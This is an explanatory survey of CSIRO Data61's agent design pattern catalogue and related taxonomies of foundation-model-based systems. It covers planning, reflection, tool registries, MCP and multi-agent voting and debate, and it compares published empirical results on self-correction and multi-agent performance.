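# The agent design pattern catalogue and the taxonomy of foundation-model-based systems by Liming Zhu and colleagues

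## The papers, their authors and how they were made

Researchers at Data61, the digital research arm of Australia's national science agency CSIRO, published the agent design pattern catalogue and the taxonomy of foundation-model-based systems between 2023 and 2024 as design guides for people who build software on large AI models. The taxonomy lays out the choices open to a designer, such as whether to pay for access to another company's model or train one in-house. The catalogue describes 18 solutions that recur in the design of AI agents. Overlapping teams wrote two companion papers, a reference architecture (a template that designers can adapt when they build an agent) and a later taxonomy devoted to agents.

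### Terms

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are the most familiar example. In *A Taxonomy of Foundation Model Based Systems*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) contrast foundation models with conventional AI models, which a team trains from scratch for a single task on data collected and labelled for that task. An organisation that uses someone else's foundation model avoids most of that work but cannot inspect the model's inner workings, and much of the group's research deals with the consequences.

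Software architecture means the parts of a software system, the relations between them and the properties of both. A quality attribute is a property of how well the system works, such as its reliability, cost, security or explainability. Two systems can do the same job and differ greatly in these attributes. An architectural pattern is a reusable solution to a design problem that recurs in a given context. In this field, a taxonomy classifies design options so that an architect can compare the alternatives for a given part of the system. The same technique may appear in both a pattern catalogue, which describes it at length and on its own, and a taxonomy, which describes it briefly alongside the alternatives.

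Liu, Lo and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Design Pattern Catalogue*, use "agent" to mean a system that seeks goals and makes plans. The user states a broad goal, and the system works out the intermediate steps and carries them out. They exclude the sense of acting on another's behalf. An early version of the catalogue excluded a narrower sense, AI that acts for a person under strictly predefined rules, without planning. Under either wording, the catalogue does not cover a program that issues refunds for a shop by following a fixed script.

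### Authors and sequence

The system taxonomy came first. Lu and colleagues posted it in May 2023 and published it in April 2024 at CAIN, a conference on engineering AI systems. They named a list of design patterns as their next task. The agent reference architecture, *Towards Responsible Generative AI* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), appeared in November 2023 and was published the following year in the companion proceedings of the International Conference on Software Architecture. The pattern catalogue followed in May 2024, with a revision in November. It has since appeared in a journal, and *Agentic Design Patterns* (Dao, Lam and colleagues, 2026), a critique from outside the group, cites it as a 2025 article in volume 220 of the *Journal of Systems and Software*. The most recent of the four is the agent taxonomy, *A Taxonomy of Architecture Options for Foundation Model-based Agents* (Zhou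 and colleagues, 2024), which was first posted in August 2024 and revised under a new title in September 2026.

Liming Zhu co-authored all four papers but is not the first author of any. Qinghua Lu is first author of the system taxonomy and the reference architecture, and Zhu is second author of both. Yue Liu is first author of the catalogue, followed by Sin Kit Lo, Lu and Zhu. Zhou is first author of the agent taxonomy, and Zhu is fourth.

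Lu was team leader of the Responsible AI science team at Data61 in February 2024, when she summarised the reference architecture for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute in *Responsible Generative AI* (2024). Liu's web page lists the catalogue among his work as a research engineer at Data61, a post he held from September 2023 to March 2025. He took his doctorate at the University of New South Wales in 2024 under Lu, Zhu and Hye-Young Paik, and then moved to the Australian National University. CSIRO's official profile, *Dr Liming Zhu*, lists Zhu as a Research Director at CSIRO, a former head of Data61 and a conjoint professor at the University of New South Wales. CSIRO lists his area as Software and Computational Systems, within its new Technology Research Unit. In May 2026 CSIRO (2026) announced that it would combine Data61 with its manufacturing unit and gradually retire the Data61 name, which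 appears on these papers.

### The review behind the system taxonomy

Lu and colleagues began by asking how developers pretrain and adapt foundation models, what the main architectural decisions are in systems that use them, and how a designer can build responsible AI into such a system. To find relevant studies, they started from *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, the 2021 Stanford paper that introduced the term "foundation model", and collected later papers that cited it, a method called forward snowballing.

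The search returned 810 citing studies. The team kept papers on foundation-model-based systems or on responsible AI for foundation models. It dropped papers in languages other than English, surveys, dissertations, books, and conference papers that had a longer journal version. That left 80, and a quality assessment cut the number to 72. One researcher then extracted the answers to the three questions, and three others joined in the analysis that produced the categories. The team also drew on its own project experience for the taxonomy, and it adapted part of the responsible-AI category from a pattern catalogue that several of its members had written earlier.

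Lu and colleagues describe their method as a systematic literature review, a survey of research that follows a stated procedure for finding, selecting and assessing studies. They concede that it was not a complete systematic review because they did not draw up search terms, so it would miss any relevant study that did not cite the seed paper. They argue that the seed paper is so central to the field that snowballing from it will find the most relevant work. This is plausible for academic papers but less so for the work of practising engineers, who often describe their designs in blog posts and documentation that cite nothing.

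They also concede that the seed paper's date excluded all work from before 2021, but respond that the selected studies fit the theme closely. The loss is probably small, since the term "foundation model" dates from that year. Older ideas could still enter through the authors' own reading, and the software connector, one of the taxonomy's central ideas, comes from a 2000 paper.

Lu and colleagues give a weaker answer on publication bias. Journals and conferences accept positive findings more readily than null or negative ones, so a review of published work tends to make the techniques it covers look better than they are. They respond that they reviewed every included study thoroughly, but this cannot reveal failures that nobody published. To address the risk that one person's expertise had biased the selection and extraction, they say they consulted four independent researchers, but they give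 no figure for how often the four agreed.

### The agent reference architecture

For agents, the group ran a new review, this time using search terms. The main ones were "foundation model" and "agent", along with "large language model" and two abbreviations as supporting terms. After snowballing and a quality assessment, the group had 57 studies from universities and industry. It also drew on two of its own projects, an agent for scientific discovery and an assistant for responsible AI. From these sources it put together one general design and marked the places where a builder can choose between patterns.

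In that design, an agent first gathers context about what the user wants and turns the goal into prompts. Its short-term memory is whatever fits in the context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. Everything else sits in long-term memory, and the agent must retrieve it before the model can use it. A planning component breaks the goal into steps and may revise them after feedback. An execution engine then carries out the steps, tracks their progress, and calls on external tools or other agents when needed. Lu and colleagues add a set of "responsible AI plugins", including guardrails that filter the model's inputs and outputs, a recorder that logs the data passing through each component, and an explainer that gives the reasons for the agent's outputs. They also distinguish agents that mainly plan and delegate from agents that do the delegated work.

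To check the design, the team compared it with two existing systems, MetaGPT and HuggingGPT, and noted what, if anything, in each system corresponded to each component of the design. MetaGPT is a set of agents that divide the work of a software project by role. HuggingGPT uses a language model to pick other AI models from the Hugging Face online collection, based on their written descriptions, and runs them in sequence.

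MetaGPT had counterparts to most of the listed components, including both kinds of memory, self-reflection (it runs its code, finds faults and revises) and guardrails that limit what each role may do. It had no recorder and could not detect suitable tools. HuggingGPT had both of these features but lacked long-term memory, self-reflection, cooperation between roles and guardrails. Neither system used anything beyond the user's request, such as screen activity or gestures, to infer the user's goal.

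Lu and colleagues conclude that their architecture is "complete and usable" because both systems fit into it. That is a generous conclusion. Builders are free to leave components out, so a component missing from one of the systems did not count against the architecture. The mapping could have failed only if MetaGPT or HuggingGPT had contained some important part with no place in the scheme. Two systems are a small sample for that test, and both were familiar to the group, since the January 2024 version of its system taxonomy cites them as examples of a model that coordinates other components. The mapping does show that one vocabulary can describe two quite different agents. Lu and colleagues did not build an agent from the template, so they did not test whether starting from it helps an architect produce a better one.

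### The pattern catalogue

Like the reference architecture, the catalogue is based on a review of 57 studies, and the matching number suggests that it was the same review. Liu and colleagues then searched more widely for known uses, meaning existing systems or studies in which a pattern appears.

Every entry in the pattern catalogue follows the same template. It gives the context in which a designer meets the problem, the problem itself, the forces (the considerations that make it hard to solve), the solution, benefits, drawbacks, known uses and related patterns. For example, in retrieval augmented generation, which the system taxonomy also covers, a company wants a model to answer questions about its internal documents (context), but the model did not see them in training (problem). Retraining is expensive or impossible, and the documents may be too long for the context window (forces).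 So the system searches the documents for passages related to each question and adds them to the prompt (solution).

The heading for forces separates this format from a list of tips because it requires the writer to explain why the obvious answer is not good enough. Readers whose projects lack those forces can see that they may not need the pattern.

The table groups the 18 patterns by function. In the third row, "model call" means one request to a foundation model and its response.

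| Function | Patterns | What they do or where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the goal | Passive goal creator; proactive goal creator | Work from the user's stated request, or also from signals such as screen activity |
| Preparing input and output | Prompt/response optimiser; retrieval augmented generation | Refine the wording and format, or add outside knowledge |
| Querying the model | One-shot model querying; incremental model querying | One model call for the whole plan, or a call at each step |
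| Generating the plan | Single-path plan generator; multi-path plan generator | One next step at each point, or several candidates |
| Reflecting on the plan | Self-reflection; cross-reflection; human reflection | Feedback from the agent itself, from another agent or model, or from a person |
| Cooperation between agents | Voting-based; role-based; debate-based cooperation | Agents vote, divide the work, or argue until they agree |
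| Finding and connecting tools | Tool/agent registry; agent adapter | A directory of tools and agents, and an interface to them |
| Control and testing | Multimodal guardrails; agent evaluator | Filter text, images and other data, or test the agent's performance |

### Known uses and measured benefits

Software engineers have long accepted patterns based on examples. The usual test is the "rule of three", which requires a pattern's author to identify three known and significantly different instances of it. In *Pattern Discovery and Validation Using Scientific Research Methods*, Riehle and colleagues (2021) consider this scientifically weak and remark that one could euphemistically call it "convenience sampling", the use of whatever cases are at hand.

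The known uses in the catalogue show only that the patterns exist and can be built. If several independent teams have built agents that debate one another, then debate between agents is a workable design, and a common name for it is useful. But a known use is not evidence that the pattern delivers the benefits listed in its entry, such as higher accuracy or lower cost. The teams may have adopted it because it was fashionable, or their agents may have succeeded for other reasons. A search for examples will also rarely find projects that tried the pattern and gave it up.

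Dao and colleagues object to the catalogue on different grounds. They argue that the group worked "bottom-up", collecting features from existing agents, and so produced a useful inventory but no theory of why the components interact as they do. They add that many entries are high-level choices, such as which type of plan generator to use, whereas a classic pattern would specify how components work together. The paired entries in the table lend this some support, although an architect who has to make such a choice may not mind. Dao and colleagues derive 12 patterns of their own from systems theory. They apply these on paper to one well-known agent design, ReAct, but they too leave quantitative tests to future work.

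To measure a pattern's benefit, researchers would have to run the same agent on the same tasks with and without the pattern, and record accuracy, cost and any other quality attributes the entry mentions. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the quality attributes in their catalogue still need to be quantified. Until someone does that for a given pattern, its listed benefits and drawbacks are informed expectations, which an architect should test on their own system.

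## Patterns for setting goals, planning and reflection

Ten of the catalogue's 18 patterns cover how an agent settles on a goal, draws up a plan and checks it before acting. To illustrate all ten, suppose a user in Sydney asks an agent to arrange a long weekend in Hobart. The plan has four steps (flight, hotel, day trip and restaurant), each with three options. The counts of model calls for this trip are illustrative and do not come from the catalogue.

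### From request to goal

A passive goal creator works from what the user types. It adds related material from memory to the prompt, such as past conversations and examples of good and bad results, then passes a clarified goal to the planning component. For the trip, it might find that the user always travels with a partner and turn the request into "two people, Friday evening to Monday". In the *Agent Design Pattern Catalogue*, Liu and colleagues list ease of use and speed among the benefits, since the user only has to type. The drawback is that people differ in how well they write prompts, and a vague prompt leaves the goal uncertain.

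A proactive goal creator also uses information that the user did not type. It requests data from detectors, such as cameras or screenshot tools, which capture gestures or the layout of an app's screen. If the user has a flight search open, the agent can read the dates from it. Liu and colleagues expect this to produce more accurate and complete goals and improve access for people whose disabilities make a dialogue box hard to use. The one drawback they list is overhead, mainly from the extra tools. They do not list privacy, which would be a more serious objection for many users, although they advise that the agent notify users when it captures their surroundings.

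The goal then goes to a prompt/response optimiser, which fits it into a template. A typical template holds instructions, a few worked examples and a slot for the goal. For the trip, the template might also require the answer as a table with one price per row, so that a booking tool can read it. The stated benefits are a consistent format, a closer match to the user's goal and easier exchange with other software. However, a template cannot supply details the user left out, and developers may have to edit many templates when requirements change.

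### From goal to plan

Two of the next four patterns concern how often the agent calls the model, and the other two concern the shape of the plan. These choices are separate, although Liu and colleagues link one-shot querying with single-path plans and incremental querying with multi-path plans. In the earlier reference architecture, Lu and colleagues allow either kind of querying with either kind of plan, and they describe MetaGPT as building a single path incrementally.

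With one-shot model querying, the agent sends the model the goal and constraints and gets the whole plan back in one call. This is quick, cheap and simple. However, it can oversimplify a complex task and may give few reasons for each step, and everything relevant has to fit in one context window. With incremental model querying, the agent makes four calls for the trip. It picks a flight, then includes that flight in the prompt when it asks for a hotel, and so on. The user can step in between calls, and the agent can spread a long context over several prompts. Liu and colleagues also expect this approach to make the reasoning more certain and better explained, but to take more time and money.

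A single-path plan generator produces a chain of steps, each with one successor. The catalogue's example is chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. The plan gives the user a clear route to the goal but leaves little room for different preferences.

A multi-path plan generator proposes several candidates at each step. The standard example is tree-of-thoughts, in which the agent explores several lines of reasoning before it commits to one. For example, an agent planning a trip could use 1 call to propose three flights, 3 calls to propose three hotels for each flight, 9 to add three day trips to each combination, and 27 to add three restaurants to each of those. That makes 40 calls and 81 complete plans, which the agent still has to rank.

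Pruning limits the number of model calls. If the agent keeps only the best two partial plans after each step, the first step takes 1 call and each of the three later steps takes 2, so generation takes 7 calls. The agent scores three candidates at the first step and six at each later step, which adds 21 calls if it scores them one at a time, or 4 if it scores all of a step's candidates together. However, the agent may discard a more expensive flight at the first step even though only that flight would arrive in time for the best day trip.

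| Way of planning the trip | Calls to generate | Calls to score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot, single path | 1 | 0 | One plan |
| Incremental, single path | 4 | 0 | One plan |
| Three options per step, user chooses | 4 | 0 | One plan, after four choices by the user |
| Full tree | 40 | 0 | 81 unranked plans |
| Best two partial plans kept | 7 | 21 | Six complete plans with scores |

As the third row shows, the multi-path entry covers two different designs. AutoGPT, one of its known uses, runs a tree-of-thoughts search by itself. Google's Gemini, another known use, offers the user a set of choices, waits for a reply and then offers the next set. The benefit of matching human preferences applies mostly to the second design, as does the only drawback the entry lists, extra communication between user and agent. An architect who wants an automatic search should worry more about model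 calls, which the entry does not mention.

### Where the patterns overlap

Self-consistency, in which the agent asks the model the same question several times and takes the most common answer, is harder to classify. Liu and colleagues describe it under single-path planning and also give it as an example of self-reflection. In the reference architecture, Lu and colleagues describe it next to single-path planning, but cite self-consistent chain-of-thought as an example of both multi-path planning and one-shot querying.

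These descriptions cannot all hold under the catalogue's own definitions. The technique is best described as repeated single-path planning followed by a vote. Each sample is a complete path that doesn't branch from steps shared with the others, as it would in a tree. There is no self-reflection, because the model never criticises anything. For budgeting, the technique is not one-shot either, since five samples require five calls. It also suits short answers better than plans. With 81 possible weekends, five samples may well produce five different plans and no winner, in which case the agent would have to vote on each step separately.

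The group moved the boundary between planning and reflection again in its later agent taxonomy. The retitled revision, *Analysis of Architecture Options for Foundation-Model-Based Agents* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026), classifies chain-of-thought and tree-of-thoughts as mechanisms of reflection but keeps single-path and multi-path generators under planning. This makes some sense, because written-out steps are easier to check and a tree search has to compare its branches. But a development team can't work out what to build from a pattern name alone. It also has to decide how many calls the agent makes, whether the alternatives share steps, and who or what judges them.

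### Reviewing the plan

The three reflection patterns all take a draft plan and the reasoning behind it, and return a revised plan. They differ in where the criticism comes from.

In self-reflection, the agent reviews its own reasoning, looks for an early error that affected later steps and corrects the plan. It can save the result in memory for future tasks. Each round takes a critique call and a revision call, so two rounds raise the incremental plan for Hobart from 4 calls to 8. The catalogue lists the benefits as more certain reasoning, explanations for the user, improvement over time and no need to communicate with other agents. The drawbacks are added complexity and dependence on how well the agent can assess its own work.

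Cross-reflection sends the plan to a different agent or model for review, and the exchange can continue until the reviewer approves. Two rounds still add 4 calls, but two of them go to the reviewer, which may be priced differently. Several reviewers can vote, debate or divide the work by role. Liu and colleagues value the range of views and the ability to replace a reviewer without affecting the rest of the system. However, the quality of the plan is limited by the quality of the reviewers, the agent has to weigh their comments fairly, and responsibility becomes hard to trace if bad advice causes harm.

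In human reflection, the agent shows its plan and reasoning log to the user or an outside expert, who comments until satisfied. Two rounds add only two revision calls, plus the person's time. The user can object to a 6 a.m. flight that no model had reason to rule out. But people also give vague or skewed feedback, and the agent may misread their feelings.

### Evidence on self-correction

The claim that self-reflection makes reasoning more certain can be tested, and the most useful tests distinguish between two sources of feedback. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026), a study of small language models, calls feedback intrinsic when the model generates it from its own knowledge and extrinsic when it draws on an outside source, such as a tool or a retrieved document.

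Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, compared self-correction with and without outside tools on about 100 questions from each of seven datasets. They ran one method, Reflexion, both ways. Reflexion has a model write advice to itself after an attempt and then try again, and it is the catalogue's first known use of self-reflection. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, average accuracy across models started at 75.12%. It fell by 10.11 points with Reflexion without tools and rose by 6.24 points with Reflexion with tools. On HotpotQA, a question-answering set, accuracy fell by 11.24 points without tools and rose by 7.22 points with them.

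The same paper contains a result that conflicts with this. In a separate analysis of costs on 150 MATH problems, Reflexion scored 72.8% without tools and 74.5% with them, both above the baseline of 68.5%. The version with tools scored higher both times, but it is unclear from the paper whether Reflexion without tools makes results worse. Tools are evidently not necessary for improvement, since other methods did well without outside help. For example, Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answer, gained 6.65 points on MATH and 22.13 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

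A review can also damage a correct answer. Tie and colleagues measured this with one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on three of the harder datasets. A method without outside sources corrected 40.8% of wrong answers but made 7.5% of right ones wrong. A method that retrieved evidence corrected 47.1% and made 4.5% wrong. If those rates held elsewhere, the first method would lower the accuracy of any agent that was already right more than about 84% of the time, because there would be too few errors to correct. The threshold for the second would be about 91%.

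The type of task matters as much as the method. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models revise their answers without outside feedback. The largest gains came on SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, where a solution is hard to find but easy to check. Mistral Large's accuracy rose from 34.62% to 64.96%, and DeepSeek V3.1's from 78.63% to 92.74%. Across the five models, revision removed about two thirds of the errors and changed at most 2.1% of answers from right to wrong.

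On harder-to-check questions, that figure reached 13.25%, for Claude Haiku 4.5 on multiple-choice reasoning questions. The model began with 35% correct, so it changed more than a third of its right answers to wrong ones. It corrected slightly fewer answers than it spoiled, and its score fell to 34.5%. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the strongest model on those questions, rose only from 84% to 85.07%. Stav and colleagues had two other models rate how easy each type of question was to check, and the types rated easier tended to gain more from revision (a rank correlation of 0.65, where 1 is a perfect match).

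For the Hobart trip, this suggests that self-reflection should be good at catching a plan that exceeds the budget or schedules the restaurant before the flight. There is less reason to trust it to judge whether the day trip is a good choice.

Cross-reflection has some indirect support. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) planted identical errors either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. Fourteen open models without special training in reasoning often corrected the error in the user's message but not in their own answer. Their success rate on errors in their own text was, on average, 64.5% lower. This suggests that presenting the plan as someone else's work in a second call might help, even if the same model reviews it. The effect looks much smaller for natural mistakes. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's,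 the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. A reviewer with different knowledge may do better, but Tsui did not test that.

### Feedback from the environment

Some of the best criticism comes from an agent's environment rather than from a model or a person. When a coding agent runs a program that fails, it gets an error message, often with the line at fault, which it can use to revise the code. Zhou and colleagues call this environmental reflection and add it as a fourth source of feedback. Their examples are ReAct, which alternates between a thought, an action and an observation of the result, and Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft and learns from the errors its programs produce.

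The catalogue has no pattern for feedback from the environment, although several of its known uses depend on it. Its examples of self-reflection include Reflexion, which takes the success or failure of the last attempt as an input, and an agent that bids in auctions and replans according to the state of the auction. EcoAssistant, which refines code by running it, appears under incremental querying. These systems therefore provide little evidence about an agent that has only its own opinion of its plan. Zhou and colleagues also cite ReAct and Voyager under self-reflection, which is reasonable because the model still has to interpret the result that the environment supplies.

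In the trip example, a hotel's booking system might show that no rooms are available on Saturday, which the agent could not have learned by criticising its own plan. The check takes one request to the booking system and one model call to revise the plan. It covers only the information the system provides, so a successful booking is no evidence that the hotel is pleasant. The agent can check availability before it commits, but feedback from a non-refundable purchase arrives too late.

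The results of *Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) favour feedback that identifies the broken rule, as an error message does, over a simple "failed". Weatherhead and colleagues asked eight models to write new trick questions that met several explicit rules. An automatic check picked out the failures, and each model then had to explain what went wrong and try again. The share of valid questions rose from 0.230 to 0.441. It could not have fallen, because questions that passed the first time stayed in the count. About 85% of the failed retries repeated the same kind of fault, and they attribute much of the gain to the luck of another attempt. The check used language models, whose verdicts agreed only moderately with human ones.

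### Planning with reasoning models

When the catalogue was written, developers often had to prompt a model to work step by step. Reasoning models now do this within a single call, because their training rewards reasoning at length before answering. Chain-of-thought has largely moved from the agent's architecture into the model. One-shot querying therefore no longer implies a hasty answer, and there is much less reason to split a problem into several calls.

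However, long reasoning within a call is not the same as a thorough review. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems and marked each point where a model reached a possible answer. Over 90% of the later reflections only confirmed the answer already reached. The text after the first answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the total but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. Cutting off some of this text shortened the reasoning by 24.5% and lowered accuracy by at most 2.9%.

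They also trained two ordinary models on examples with more or less reflection. More reflection in the examples improved first answers by 3.75 points on average, while later corrections added only another 0.3. Training on more reflection seems to teach models to get the answer right the first time, so a separate self-reflection step improves answers less. Tie and colleagues also found only marginal gains from extra correction in the reasoning model DeepSeek-V3.

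Unlike a mathematics problem, a plan for a weekend in Hobart has no single right answer. The trick-question task is closer to planning because it has many acceptable answers and several rules to satisfy at once, and Weatherhead and colleagues found no advantage for reasoning models on that task. All of these tests used models older than the strongest available today, so the exact figures will have changed.

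The planning patterns are still useful for what a model cannot do alone. Incremental querying makes sense when a later step depends on outside information, such as the actual price of the flight, or when the user wants to approve each stage. A multi-path generator helps if a person or a separate program will compare the alternatives, because a model that considers three hotels in its private reasoning may show the user only one. The benefit of explainability needs more caution, because Weatherhead and colleagues cite earlier findings that a model's written reasoning can omit or contradict the real basis of its answer.

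Reasoning models also make the number of calls a poorer guide to cost, since one call may contain a few lines of working or many pages. The number of calls can be a poor guide even without such models, as the cost analysis by Tie and colleagues shows. A plain chain-of-thought prompt used 1 call and an average of 1,804 tokens (the word fragments in which providers measure and bill text). RARR, the method that retrieves evidence, used 2 calls but only 533 tokens, and was more accurate, at 76.3% against 69.5%. An architect who compares the 40 calls of a full tree with the single call of a reasoning model should therefore also count tokens and waiting time.

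## Patterns for tools, cooperation between agents, guardrails and testing

The catalogue's other eight patterns help agents carry out their plans. They connect agents to tools and information, divide work among several agents, and check the results.

### Finding and using tools

A tool/agent registry is a searchable list of tools and other agents, with attributes such as capability, price and context window size. An agent that has to translate a contract, for example, can look up translation services, compare them and pick one. In the *Agent Design Pattern Catalogue*, Liu and colleagues expect a registry to make tools easier to find and quicker to compare. The earlier reference architecture by Lu and colleagues also includes a foundation model that ranks the candidates by performance, and a marketplace where people can hire specialised agents from their owners.

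A registry can lock its users into one vendor. It is also a single point of failure, since no agent can look up a tool while the registry is down, and an outside operator could manipulate the listings. How much these risks matter depends on who runs the registry. The known uses range from GPTStore, a public directory of ChatGPT-based agents, to Voyager, a Minecraft agent that keeps a private library of programs it wrote. Lock-in is a concern with a public directory but hardly applies to a private library. The entry also lists upkeep as a drawback, which applies to both.

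An agent adapter connects the agent to the tool it has chosen. The adapter retrieves the tool's manual, works out what requests the tool accepts, converts the agent's request into an accepted format and sends it. It then returns the result to the model. For the contract, it might turn a sentence of instructions into a request with a file, a language code and an account key. An adapter can also operate a program through the program's graphical interface.

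Liu and colleagues list maintenance as the adapter's drawback and lower development cost as a benefit, because nobody has to write a separate interface for each tool. The known uses they cite only partly support this saving, because people still do much of the work of explaining the tool. In AutoGen, a framework for building agents, users register each tool and describe how to use it. Plugins for another framework, Semantic Kernel, need a description of their inputs, outputs and side effects.

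Retrieval augmented generation supplies information rather than actions, and takes four steps:

1. The developer chooses the data sources.
2. The developer decides how to index them. One option is embeddings, lists of numbers that place passages with similar meanings close together. Another is a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts.
3. When a query arrives, the agent encodes it and searches the index for the most relevant passages.
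4. The agent reranks and filters the passages before the model uses them.

Maintaining the index takes storage and computing power, and the model still relies mainly on its training, which can limit its accuracy in a specialised field. Liu and colleagues also count data privacy as a benefit, since a company does not have to train a model on its confidential documents. That benefit is only secure if the company runs the model itself, because a prompt sent to an outside provider's model includes the retrieved passages.

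### The Model Context Protocol

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems (Agentic AI Foundation, *MCP 2026 Spec Changes*). A tool's provider sets up a server that describes the tool in a shared format, and any compatible agent can then find and call it. Connecting 10 agents to 20 tools would take 200 custom connections, but with a shared format developers need only 30, one for each agent and one for each tool. By July 2026, developers were downloading the protocol's main software kits close to half a billion times a month, according to its lead maintainers, Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), in *The 2026-07-28 Specification*.

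The catalogue's registry and adapter entries address the needs that later made the Model Context Protocol (MCP) popular, since agents must discover tools and communicate with them in a consistent way. Liu and colleagues also note that a detailed description of an interface helps an agent to use it. But they leave the translation to the agent's side, where an adapter interprets each tool's manual. With MCP, the tool's provider does most of this work once for all agents. An adapter is still useful for software without an MCP server, such as an old accounting program that the agent has to operate through its screen.

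The two entries do not cover how a tool verifies which agent is calling, on whose behalf, and what that agent may do. Permission has turned out to be a large part of the problem. The July 2026 specification strengthened authorisation, but a month later *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) still listed agent identity, security and messages between agents as priorities. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that the July version leaves developers to enforce security that the protocol used to handle.

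The Model Context Protocol's designers first built it for one application talking to a server on the same computer, as Jaiswal (2026) explains in *MCP 2026-07-28*. The July version drops the persistent connection that this setup relied on, so that a service can spread requests across many servers.

### Voting, roles and debate

In voting-based cooperation, a coordinator agent drafts a response and suggests several ways to improve it. The other agents vote on the suggestions, with equal or weighted votes, and the coordinator can revise the draft to match the result. With three voters, this takes 4 model calls, or 5 if the coordinator revises the draft. Liu and colleagues warn that a few agents may gain enough voting power to compromise the result.

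In role-based cooperation, agents form a hierarchy. A planner breaks the goal into tasks, and an assigner gives each task to a worker with suitable skills or does it itself. If no suitable worker exists, a creator agent can create one. If an agent fails, another with the same role can replace it. Lu and colleagues treat auctions as a special case, in which an auctioneer proposes a task and other agents bid for it.

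In debate-based cooperation, agents work without a coordinator. Each agent answers the question, sends its answer to the others and revises it after reading theirs. Three agents that each give a first answer and then debate for two rounds make 9 calls in total. The debate ends when the agents agree or after a fixed number of rounds. The entry gives no rule for choosing an answer if they still disagree, so a builder has to add one. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey, found that agents had to agree unanimously in 20.6% of cases and that a judge weighed the arguments in another 13.4%.

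Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, compared seven rules for making decisions among agents. They found that voting improved performance by 13.2% on reasoning tasks, while consensus improved it by 2.8% on knowledge tasks. More rounds of discussion before a vote made the results worse.

| Pattern | Who coordinates | How the agents decide | What an auditor can trace | Calls in a small example |
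|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | The agent that wrote the draft | They count votes, equal or weighted | How each agent voted | 4 (one draft, three votes) |
| Roles | A planner and an assigner | Each decides within its role | Which agent had which task | 6 (a plan, an assignment, four tasks) |
| Debate | Nobody | They agree or reach a limit on rounds | The arguments and revisions | 9 (three first answers, six revisions) |

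Liu and colleagues list accountability as a benefit of voting and of roles, but not of debate. Voting only has this benefit if the system verifies each agent's identity and keeps a record. Even then, the record identifies software, and the people who might be liable are harder to identify. Lu and colleagues point out that an agent's owner, the provider of its model and the providers of its tools may share accountability. If one company runs all the voting agents on the same model, even a perfect voting record adds little to what an investigator already knows about who was responsible.

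A debate also uses more tokens than the same number of separate answers, because agents have to read one another's answers. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), which presents a method for comparing agent systems fairly, gives a formula for how many separate answers would use as many tokens as a debate. For K agents that each answer T times, the number is KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r, where r is the answer's share of the total tokens in a prompt and its answer. In the nine-call debate, K and T are both 3, so the formula gives 9 + 12r. If answers are as long as prompts, r is one half and the debate uses as many tokens as 15 separate answers.

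### One agent or several

Researchers often compare a team of agents with a single answer from one model, so the team may win simply because it made more attempts. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the effect of extra attempts from the effect of debate. They had five copies of a small model answer questions from seven datasets, on subjects including arithmetic, medicine and common sense. For the vote, a program took the most common of the five first answers, which needs 5 model calls and no coordinator. For the debate, the agents then read one another's answers and revised their own. Two rounds of this bring the total to 15 calls.

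| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Debate, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Vote on first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |

On average, the vote beat debate with a third of the calls, and longer debates did worse than short ones. But with Qwen, the two-round debate beat the vote on four of the seven datasets, by up to 2.7 points, though it scored 76% on arithmetic against the vote's 99%.

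Choi and colleagues explain the result with a mathematical model in which an agent updates its belief by counting its peers' answers. In the model, agents with wrong answers are as persuasive as agents with right ones, so the average belief in the correct answer stays the same from round to round. Voting, however, magnifies a small lead. If five agents are each right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 84% of the time. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain is usually smaller.

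Other comparisons with equal budgets gave similar results. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave each system the same number of reasoning tokens for questions that require several linked facts. With 1,000 tokens, a single agent averaged 41.8% and a debate between agents averaged 38.8%. With 10,000, they were almost level, at 42.6% and 42.0%. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a multi-agent system beat a single answer. The advantage disappeared in 53 of them when the baseline drew several answers from one model.

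Tran and Kiela offer a theoretical reason. Messages between agents cannot contain more information about the answer than the full context they came from, so a single agent that uses its context well has nothing to gain from them, though one that uses it badly might. When the researchers replaced 70% of the tokens in the context with random ones, a team that worked in sequence did better than a single agent. A team should also have an advantage if each member holds different evidence and the team shares it well. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested teams with divided evidence on four-choice questions, the debating agents scored below random guessing.

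All of these tests used questions with short answers. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, studied agents that use tools over many steps. They ran 260 configurations of models, tasks and team structures, with the same prompts and tools and matched limits on total steps. On financial analysis, a single agent scored 34.9%, a debating team 60.9% and a team under a central coordinator 63.1%. The order reversed on planning tasks in Minecraft, where the single agent scored 56.8%, the debating team 33.2% and the coordinated team 28.2%.

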